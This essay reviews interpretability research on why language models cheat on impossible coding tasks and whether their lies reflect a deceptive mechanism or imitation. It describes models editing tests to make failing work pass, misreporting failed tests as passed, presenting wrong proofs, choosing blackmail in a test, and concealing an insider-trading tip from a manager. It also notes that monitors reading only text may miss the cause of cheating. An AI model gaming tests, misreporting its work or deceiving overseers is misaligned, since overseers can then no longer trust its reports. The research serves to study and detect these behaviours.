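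When the researchers steered the model away from calm, it wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and then cheated. Steering it toward desperation increased cheating by as much, but in some cases its reasoning stayed methodical and showed no emotion, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed what was causing the cheating.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that a model driven by desperation should sound desperate, and so takes the calm tone as evidence that the vector doesn't represent an emotion. The vector may instead represent a situation that people describe as desperate, such as having no good options left. But people can hide their desperation and act methodically, so the calm tone is weak evidence.

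Peiris also draws on Anthropic's system card, a safety report, for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved, its "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed. The reading dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case and rose again when it briefly doubted that this would work. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions. However, a person who mistakenly thought the proof was right would be satisfied too.

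In a different set of tasks in the system card, positive emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and negative ones made it stop and think. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that distress leads to misconduct. Desperation doesn't always lead to cheating either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a case in which the "desperate" reading rose because Claude had used up much of its computing budget, and Claude responded by working more efficiently. In a system card case, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. The reading rose gradually as the model tried stranger and stranger workarounds, and the model finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

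### A direction for tasks that go badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a direction from stories about work, instead of the stories about feelings used for the "desperate" vector. They had Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B write short passages about 50 tasks, from merging computer code to tuning an old piano. In some passages the work advances, while in others attempts fail and fixes break something else. The researchers told the models not to mention emotions or state how the task was going, so a passage might report only that the same error had appeared for the third time.

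Their collection has 1,774 stories, none of which involves cheating. They subtracted the average activation for tasks going well from the average for tasks going badly, and again removed directions common in neutral text. They call the result *task badness* and report it as a percentage of the activation's length:

reading = 100 × (h·v) / ‖h‖,

where h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If an activation has length 200 and extends 12 along v, the reading is 6%.

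Leaving cheating out of the stories makes the later results more informative. If task badness predicts cheating, it must be because of something a failing coding task has in common with a story about a badly tuned piano. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) instead built a direction from transcripts in which a model cheated or declined to. The words most closely associated with that direction include "trick" and "disguised," so it may detect talk of cheating.

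Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether the direction responds to failure by telling each model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The reading rose with N until about the tenth failure and then flattened, while raising M had no comparable effect, so the direction doesn't just respond to large numbers. It may still respond to the count of failures rather than to how the task is going. Telling the model that each failure had narrowed the problem down would help distinguish these two possibilities.

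### Before and after the cheating

The researchers recorded 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on impossible tasks and 48 in which it failed without cheating. In the cheating runs, the average reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first edit to a test. In the honest runs, it rose by only 0.2 points over a comparable period. After the edit, the reading in the cheating runs peaked at 6.5% and then fell to 0.8% by the last three turns, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. The reading in the honest runs ended at 5.6%.

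Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret the fall in the reading as relief. But any measure of failure would fall at that point, because a successful edit makes the tests pass. Researchers could check this by repairing the contradictory test themselves partway through a run. If the reading fell just as far, the fall would not be specific to cheating.

The rise before the edit depends partly on how the researchers aligned the runs. They aligned the cheating runs at the first edit. The honest runs have no such edit, so they aligned those at the turn when cheating typically occurred. Suppose the reading goes up and down in every run and cheating tends to happen at a high point. Aligning the cheating runs at the edit puts their high points together, so their average rises. The honest runs reach their high points at different times, so their average stays flat even if each run rises just as much.

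The individual runs suggest that something like this happened. At some point, 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which the cheating runs typically cheated. A long run has many chances to reach a given level, so this doesn't show that the two groups were alike. But an alarm set at that level would have gone off in about 35 of the 48 honest runs. The rise in the reading within a run is more useful than its level. In 85% of the cheating runs, the reading was higher just before the edit than 10 to 20 turns earlier, and the size of this rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77.

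Readings for "guilty," "ashamed" and "remorseful" predicted cheating almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74. These readings also rose before the forbidden edit, so Qwen may already have been considering it, which could have raised task badness too. Aligning the runs at the first mention of changing the tests would show how much of the rise comes before that mention.

Some of the rise may also come from the model approaching a decision, whatever it decides. Meek and colleagues found that their direction for cheating and their direction for declining to cheat had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They suggest that the shared part reflects pressure to finish the task. Researchers could test whether task badness leads to cheating specifically by aligning the honest runs at the turn where the model decides not to cheat.

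### Steering against task badness

Steering gives stronger evidence than these comparisons. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted different amounts of task badness, each set as a fraction of the activation's length. In runs where the model didn't cheat, they also checked how often it responded to a rejection by pointing out that the tests contradict each other.

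| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| 0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Cheating disappears in the last row because the model misreads its failures. In 13 of 20 runs at that strength, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after receiving a message that the test had failed. A model that treats its program as working has no reason to cheat. If it has really misread the results, its false reports are errors rather than lies, but they are no more useful to the user than lies would be. Someone who measured only cheating would have judged this the best setting.

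Checking the model on the solvable version of the task would have missed the problem, because the model still solved that version in all 20 runs and was right to report that the test had passed. Misreading may also explain part of the drop at 0.375, so the best evidence comes from amounts up to 0.25. In that range, the model kept recognizing that the tests were impossible, and its scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

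With steering at 0.25, the model mostly kept trying honest fixes for longer. The runs that still ended in cheating did so at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45, and the others kept submitting fixes until they reached the submission limit. With a higher limit, some of those might have ended in cheating too. The steered model also didn't stop and report that the task was impossible, which is the correct behavior on this benchmark.

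Steering in the other direction increased cheating. On a second task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, adding task badness raised the rate to 75% at 0.125 and 87% at 0.25. The model abandoned honest fixes sooner and wrote about going in circles.

Most other directions had smaller effects. Subtracting desperation at 0.25 on the first task lowered cheating to 64%, and subtracting a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%. Subtracting a random direction made no difference, but subtracting nostalgia lowered cheating to 83%, so a small part of the reduction may have nothing to do with failure.

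These results come from two tasks in the same software project. Running one task many times can show that an effect is reliable on that task, but not that it holds for others. The steering was also much stronger than anything that occurred naturally. The reading rose by 2.3% of the activation's length before a typical cheat, while the steering in the main result was 25%. The natural rise may therefore have only a small influence on cheating.

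A method that Meek and colleagues used on their own directions could test this more directly. It sets an upper limit τ on the activation's component p along a direction v, and leaves activations below the limit alone:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v.

If the limit τ is 5, a component of 8 becomes 5, and a component of 4 stays at 4. Such limits reportedly reduced cheating without much loss of ability. Researchers could use the same method to cap task badness at the level typical of ten turns before a cheat. If cheating then fell, the natural rise in task badness would be part of the cause.

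### Different results in other models

In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness also rises with the number of failures, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from honest failure. On the problems with the zzz function, the reading was high throughout the runs that ended in cheating and just as high in those that failed honestly. In one run, the model wrote after 23 failures, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat," but the reading alone couldn't have distinguished this run from one that failed honestly. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS may differ in this respect because it writes little reasoning between its actions.

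Steering GPT-OSS also gave weaker evidence. On one problem, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating. One of two random directions lowered cheating even further, to 1 run in 146. It also made the model write three times as much and solve the problem honestly 60% of the time. Under a rule set in advance, the researchers could not attribute the reduction to task badness specifically.

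Gemma's results were closer to Qwen's. On one impossible task, Gemma cheated in 42% of runs. Subtracting the task badness direction lowered that rate to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 56%. A comparable random direction had no significant effect.

On CheatBench, steering did not significantly change how often Gemma cheated. It cheated in 35% of runs without steering, 32% with task badness subtracted and 43% with it added. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state drives cheating only when the model recognizes it as cheating. That is possible, but 100 runs per condition are too few to rule out a modest effect. Also, in most of the runs where Gemma cheated, it had received at most one rejection before opening the competitor's file, so little pressure from failure could have built up.

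### Distress or lack of progress

Repeated failure may produce something like distress in these models, which makes them give up on honest attempts, as is thought to happen in people. A simpler explanation is that they track their progress and change their approach when the current one isn't working, and the new approach happens to be cheating. An ordinary program could also switch methods after ten failures, without anything like distress.

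Models do seem to track progress in this way. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-8B process conversations in which a model has to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash." They subtracted Qwen's activations before a paragraph satisfied the rule from its activations afterward. Steering along the resulting direction on math problems made Qwen stick with its current approach more often, while steering against it made Qwen backtrack more often. Steering with task badness also changed how long Qwen persisted.

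Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt this direction in their larger Qwen model and found that its cosine similarity with task badness was 0.00, which seems to count against the simpler explanation. But the rebuilt direction worked poorly even on its own kind of example, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with more than 0.95 in the original study, so it may not be a good measure of progress in that model. The two directions could also track different aspects of progress, with one tracking whether the current step is working and the other tracking how much has gone wrong so far.

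The best evidence for something like distress comes from splitting the task badness direction into the part that 53 emotion vectors can account for and the remainder. The emotional part makes up 34% of the direction's squared length, compared with about 1% (53/5,000) for a random direction in a space of 5,000 dimensions. Subtracting the emotional part at 0.25 lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder lowered it only to 70%. A plain record of progress wouldn't need an emotional part, and the instructions for the stories had ruled out emotion.

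The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the researchers scaled both parts up to the length of the whole task badness direction before steering. Within that direction, the emotional part has length √0.34 ≈ 0.58 and the remainder √0.66 ≈ 0.81. Scaling therefore made the emotional part about 1.7 times as strong as it is when steering with the whole direction, but the remainder only 1.2 times as strong.

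The emotion vectors may also contain information about situations, as Peiris argues, since characters in desperate stories tend to be in desperate situations. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* gives another reason to expect this overlap. The researchers trained models with rewards and punishments in a maze that had no emotional content, yet the direction for punished runs aligned with negative emotions and made words about failure and impossibility more likely. If models represent failure and distress together, splitting a direction in this way can't fully separate them.

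Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion should do more than change what a model writes. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas a model's computation is fixed. But a model's activations determine what its attention heads attend to, so steering could narrow its attention in a loose sense. Researchers could check whether steering a model toward task badness makes it attend more to the latest failure and less to the instruction not to edit the tests. If it does, the model would more closely resemble a person under pressure.

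A model could also cheat without distress, because it expects a wrong solution to pass the test. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to track a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the test will reward that solution, and its reasoning about how to exploit the test. Measuring these three things alongside task badness would show whether task badness still helps predict cheating once the model's expectations are known.

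People cheat most when they narrowly miss a goal, and researchers could test whether models do too. In some runs, they could tell a model after each of ten failures that it had passed 19 of 20 tests, and in others that it had passed 2 of 20. If cheating only reflects a lack of progress, it should be less common at 19. If it is more common at 19, the model would match the human pattern, which a simple record of progress doesn't predict.

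## Telling a deceptive mechanism from an imitated one

Adding a direction built from stories about desperate people to a model's activations can make the model cheat more. This may be because something inside the model works like human desperation, or because the model learned from stories how desperate people behave and is reproducing that behavior. The same doubt applies to lying, and its strongest form is the argument that no lie a model tells could show that the model has a process for deceiving people.

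### The imitation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Models learn from text that is full of people lying and explaining why they lied, in novels, court records, confessions and advice on haggling.
2. A program that predicts such text well will write a lie wherever a person in that position would probably have told one.
3. It can therefore produce deceptive output without having any process for deceiving people.
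4. So deceptive output is no evidence of such a process.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps, at least for a model that has only learned to predict text. But even if the third step is right, the conclusion is too strong, because a pattern of lies can be evidence even when a single lie isn't. Suppose an imitator lies 60% of the time to anyone, while a real deceiver lies 60% of the time to listeners who don't know the truth and 10% of the time to listeners who do. Both are equally likely to lie to an uninformed listener, so one such lie doesn't help distinguish them. But if a model talks to ten informed listeners and lies to only one, a deceiver is about 250 times as likely as an imitator to produce that result.

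A defender of the argument can answer that a better imitator would have learned this pattern too, since people in books rarely lie to someone who already knows the truth. That is fair, but we still have to ask how the better imitator reproduces the pattern.

### What a good imitator has to represent

Suppose a model has to predict what a used-car seller will tell a buyer about flood damage. The answer depends on whether the seller knows about the damage, whether the buyer has read the inspection report and how badly the seller needs the money. The model can rely on stock phrases when the combination is familiar, but it will predict new combinations better if it keeps track of what each person knows and wants.

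*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that training on text alone can teach a model how people's beliefs and goals lead to what they write. The paper claims only that models do this in some contexts, and that they have beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's route-planning software does. Even this limited claim may be enough to undermine the third premise. If predicting a liar involves working out what the liar knows, what the listener knows and what the liar stands to gain, then a good imitator of liars already carries out many of the steps of lying, even though it learned them by imitation.

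Anthropic's researchers take a similar view in their paper on emotion concepts. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which is easier if it represents their emotional states. Developers then train it to write an assistant character, much as a novelist would. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. In a shorter account, Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

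One detail of the blackmail test fits this account well. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep an affair quiet. It became active again when the model, in its role, reasoned about its situation and chose blackmail. The model seems to use the same representation for other people's desperation and for its character's.

An actor playing Iago has to understand how Iago deceives Othello, but isn't deceiving anyone. Similarly, a model can represent a liar's knowledge and goals without lying. To lie, it also has to use that representation to decide what to tell a real listener, or one it treats as real.

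*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, avoids the question of whether a model has a deceptive mechanism or only imitates one. It notes that many philosophers would say that if attributing beliefs and goals to a system is useful, that is evidence the system has them. For readers who reject this view, it restates its main claim in terms of roles. AI systems can learn to play deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly, and can cause harm while playing them. This claim is enough to justify monitoring models, but it doesn't tell us whether the steps behind their lies resemble ours.

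### The facsimile problem

Moral reasoning raises the same difficulty, which Haas and colleagues named the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Yuan and colleagues see an example in their results, where a model often gave a balanced list of pros and cons with little sign that it was about to recommend deception.

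Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, explained its proposed remedy to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Models have been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so researchers need new cases, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. They should then vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A model that responds to relevant reasons should change its answer when the lie is for a surprise party, but not when only the day changes.

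The same method works for lying. A deceiver should care a great deal about what the listener already knows and not at all about the day of the week.

### Two coins and four errors

Shkolnikov has tested these distinctions most fully. He starts with a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and that it won't admit it. A researcher who looked only at the result would call that deceit, but the second coin's result doesn't depend on the first coin, on any profit or on what the user will believe. That would still be true if the coins were weighted to produce the deceptive combination more often.

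He then describes four mistakes that researchers can make about language models:

- They treat a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had made the choice earlier.
- They treat an answer that came up in random sampling as the answer the model favored.
- They treat a preference for a false answer as a wish to mislead, when the model may simply be wrong.
- They treat a deceptive strategy as the model's own, when the prompt or the training data supplied it.

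He ran experiments on all four with two open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Most of the experiments measure the probabilities that a model assigns to a truthful and a deceptive answer before it produces either. They show what the answer depends on, but he didn't read or alter activations to find the steps that lead to it.

Shkolnikov tested the mistake about earlier choices with his secret-number game, using ten numbered options. When he asked each model which option it had secretly chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt contained the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. So the models can keep a secret choice, but only if it is somewhere in the text. A model that names 3 and later 7 in such a game isn't lying about its number because, unlike a person who silently picks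 one, it never had a number. A model that writes out private reasoning could have one if it wrote the number there and the reasoning stayed in its input.

To separate the effect of sampling from the models' preferences, he gave them an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained more than five warnings. In some cases, the sampling settings left both answers possible. About one in five sampled answers in those cases was false, often even though the model rated the true answer more likely. In most cases, the settings discarded the less likely answer, so no false answer could appear. How often a model gives false answers therefore depends partly on sampling settings, which have nothing to do with honesty.

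But tests should also count lies that a model rates as less likely than the truth. Suppose the probability of a lie rises from 5% to 45% when the listener can be misled. The truth is still the more likely answer, but the listener's ignorance has made lying nine times as likely. People who lie in a minority of trials show much the same pattern. Shkolnikov's later experiments account for this by measuring how much the probability changes.

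### When the listener already knows

These experiments use a stock-trading scenario in which the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it knew about the merger in advance. In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the trade. In the other, she has already seen the tip. Alpha's answer doesn't affect the trade's gains in either version.

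The models leaned more toward concealment when Amy didn't already know, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how she asked:

| Form of the question | Increase in concealment, Gemma | Increase in concealment, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" admits the tip | 59 points | 25 points |
| "Yes" conceals the tip | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

One possible explanation is that the version with the uninformed manager also makes the models more likely to answer "no" to anything. This would add to concealment when "no" conceals the tip and subtract from it when "no" admits the tip. If c is the push toward concealment and n is the push toward "no," then for Gemma

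c + n = 59 and c − n = 8,

which gives c = 33.5 and n = 25.5. For Qwen, c is 13 and n is 12. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the two pushes won't add up this neatly in practice. Still, about half of Qwen's large effect in the first row may have nothing to do with concealment.

The remaining effect resembles the human pattern of lying less when someone can check, but it might instead come from a difference in wording. The version where Amy is informed adds that she knows "the merger was communicated to you before it was public," which is the true answer to her question. Repeating the answer might make a model more likely to give it, whoever the prompt describes as knowing it. As a control, the prompt could attribute the same knowledge to a retired colleague who will never see Alpha's report. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up with different descriptions of Amy's records, but the models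 failed some of the checks on whether they had understood the descriptions, and the results didn't show that they were responding to Amy's beliefs.

### Supplied goals and supplied tactics

Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the goal of maximizing returns. He reasons that if the model were pursuing that goal, the instruction should increase concealment when concealment protects the gains and reduce it when concealment forfeits them. On questions where "yes" admits the tip, the goal increased concealment in both cases, by 12 points when it protected the gains and 3 when it forfeited them in Gemma, and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. He concludes that the effect didn't follow the stated goal. However, the increase was smaller when concealment forfeited the gains, as we might expect if the model partly pursued profit and partly played a shady trader. The models also did poorly on questions about which answer would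 lose money, so the result is weak evidence either way.

In the last experiment, one prompt told Alpha to preserve the gains and gave it a reason to hide the tip, which was that any report naming a non-public source would forfeit them. A second prompt also told Alpha how to hide the tip, by describing the trade as the result of public analysis and not mentioning the source. This addition increased concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it gave away the answer, the increases were 36 and 29 points.

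So giving these models a motive to deceive is not equivalent to telling them how, though the same is probably true of people. An employee who hears "protect our gains" will probably lie less often than one whose boss dictates the lie. A more useful test of whether a model can work out a deceptive tactic for itself would compare the prompt with the goal and the reason to one with only Alpha's role. Any rise in concealment would then have to come from the model working out, or recalling from its training, that hiding the source serves the goal.

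### Where people's lies come from

Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the goal to come from outside the system, but his stricter standard for agency requires the goal to be the system's own. Since a model's training and input determine its responses, apart from the randomness of sampling, we can always trace a deceptive goal to one or the other. He knows of no experiment that has shown otherwise, and it is hard to see how one could.

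People might not meet this standard either. *From vulnerability to duplicity*, a study of childhood adversity and deception, draws on social learning theory, which holds that people learn by observing and imitating those around them and apply what they learn elsewhere. Children have many lies to observe, since *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reports that parents commonly lie to their children while telling them to be honest.

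There is weak evidence that children pick up the habit. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* examined whether adults whose parents had lied to them more also lied more to their parents. According to the study's later *Corrigendum*, they did, but the parents' lies accounted for only 8% of the variation in lying among about 50 people, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.043). Parents and their children may also be similarly honest for other reasons.

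Children may produce the same lie in different ways at different ages. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* notes that parents report first lies at about two and a half, although most children under four fail explicit tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. In the standard experiment, an adult tells a child not to peek at a hidden toy, then leaves the child alone with it. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* cites research in which about 35% of three-year-olds lied to hide that they had broken the rule, compared with about 90% of five-year-olds. A toddler who denies peeking may only have learned that saying "no" keeps adults from getting angry, while an older child may be thinking about what the adult will believe. Both may have learned to say "no" from the same people, so knowing where a lie was learned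 doesn't tell us what mechanism produces it.

Smith and colleagues discuss a case that illustrates the same point about models. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring certain nationalities and penalizing it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language. The reward produced this behavior, but the model might have planned to get around the penalty, or it might have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities.

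Whether a mechanism is shared therefore depends on the steps that lead to a lie, not on where the liar learned them. That origin may matter more for safety. Shkolnikov worries about a model that keeps a deceptive goal when its prompts and tests change. But researchers can check whether a goal persists without knowing where it came from, and a goal learned from novels could be as persistent as any other.

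### The same verdict for different reasons

If origin can't settle the question, comparing how often models and people lie, and the reasons they give, may not settle it either. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) shows that a match on averages can be misleading. The study concerns judgments of whistleblowers rather than lies. In its scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the doctor's character and motives on a six-point scale, as people in two earlier samples, of 125 and 742, had done.

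The models rated character much as people did. Their average ratings across the four versions correlated with those of the smaller sample at 0.90 to 0.95. Their ratings of motives were less similar to people's. The table shows how much each rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
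| Acted out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought the whistleblower was a better person but no more eager to help others, and somewhat more hostile. Every model, however, attributed a stronger desire to help to the whistleblower. People who suspected hostility also thought less of the doctor's character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

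Even the agreement on character is less solid than the correlations suggest, because each correlation is calculated from only four averages. People distinguish between staying silent and going to the newspaper, but one small Llama model rated them almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.08. Its ratings still had a correlation of 0.92 with people's.

Wu and Dreher warn that none of this shows how people or models reach their judgments. People and models both gave all their ratings together, and the models often gave the maximum. A match in lying rates could also mislead, because a model that lies as often as people do might be tracking something other than gain, harm or the listener's beliefs. Researchers need to compare how lying changes with each of these factors in people and models, and then change the corresponding state inside the model.

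### An experiment that could separate the two views

A suitable task would be a version of the advisor game in which the model can choose how much to lie. The model sees three cards, each worth 1 to 10, and completes the sentence "The total of my cards is …" for a listener who will act on it. The model earns the most if the listener believes the total is b points higher than it is, with b set to −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6. As in the original game, the slope of exaggeration against b measures how strongly the incentive affects the lie, so a model with a slope of 0.5 exaggerates by half of b. The prompt doesn't contain the total, so a model that consistently shifts its answer away from the true total must have worked it out.

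The researchers would then vary who has seen the cards. In one version, only the model has seen them. In another, the listener has seen them too, so a lie can't succeed. In a control version, an uninvolved bystander has seen them but the listener hasn't. This version also mentions someone seeing the cards, so it shows whether the wording alone reduces lying. Using many different phrasings, some with irrelevant changes such as the day of the week, would make it harder for the model to rely on a familiar script. People should play the same versions, so that researchers can compare how much lying changes between versions instead of average rates of lying.

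Researchers have to build the probe from examples outside the card game. They could write stories in which one person moves a set of keys while another either watches or is out of the room, and nobody lies or gains anything. The difference between the activations in the two kinds of story gives a direction v for whether someone knows a fact. A probe using v should then correctly identify whether the listener in the card game has seen the cards, including in the control with the bystander.

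Finally, the researchers would run the version in which the listener hasn't seen the cards, remove the activation's component along v, and replace it with k, its average value when the listener has seen them:

h ← h + (k − h·v)v,

where v has length 1. If h·v is −3 and k is 2, this adds 5v. Suppose the slope is normally 0.5 when the listener hasn't seen the cards and 0.1 when the listener has. If the replacement lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, the direction accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 difference. A random change of the same size should do much less, and the model should still add up the cards correctly when b is 0.

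Researchers could try the same replacement on Yuan and colleagues' dilemma about a manager who praises someone for a teammate's work, using one version in which the manager knows who did the work and another in which the manager doesn't.

| Result | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| The slope is the same whether or not the listener has seen the cards | Imitation of how liars talk, without regard to whether the lie can work |
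| The slope falls just as much when only the bystander has seen the cards | A response to the wording |
| The slope falls only when the listener has seen the cards, but the replacement doesn't change it | Imitation, though weakly, since the model may store the listener's knowledge in more than one place |
| The replacement lowers the slope and also makes the model more honest in the dilemma | A deceptive mechanism that uses what the listener knows |

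The third result would be evidence only if the replacement had worked, so researchers should also ask the model whether the listener has seen the cards. If it still answers no after the replacement, they haven't changed what it represents about the listener, and an unchanged slope would favor neither view.

To test the character account, researchers could also ask the model to predict what another advisor would write in the same position. If the replacement changed these predictions as much as it changed the model's own messages, the model probably uses the same process to predict liars and to lie. That would support the character account and count against the third premise of the imitation argument, because the model would be imitating liars by working out what they know and what their listeners don't.
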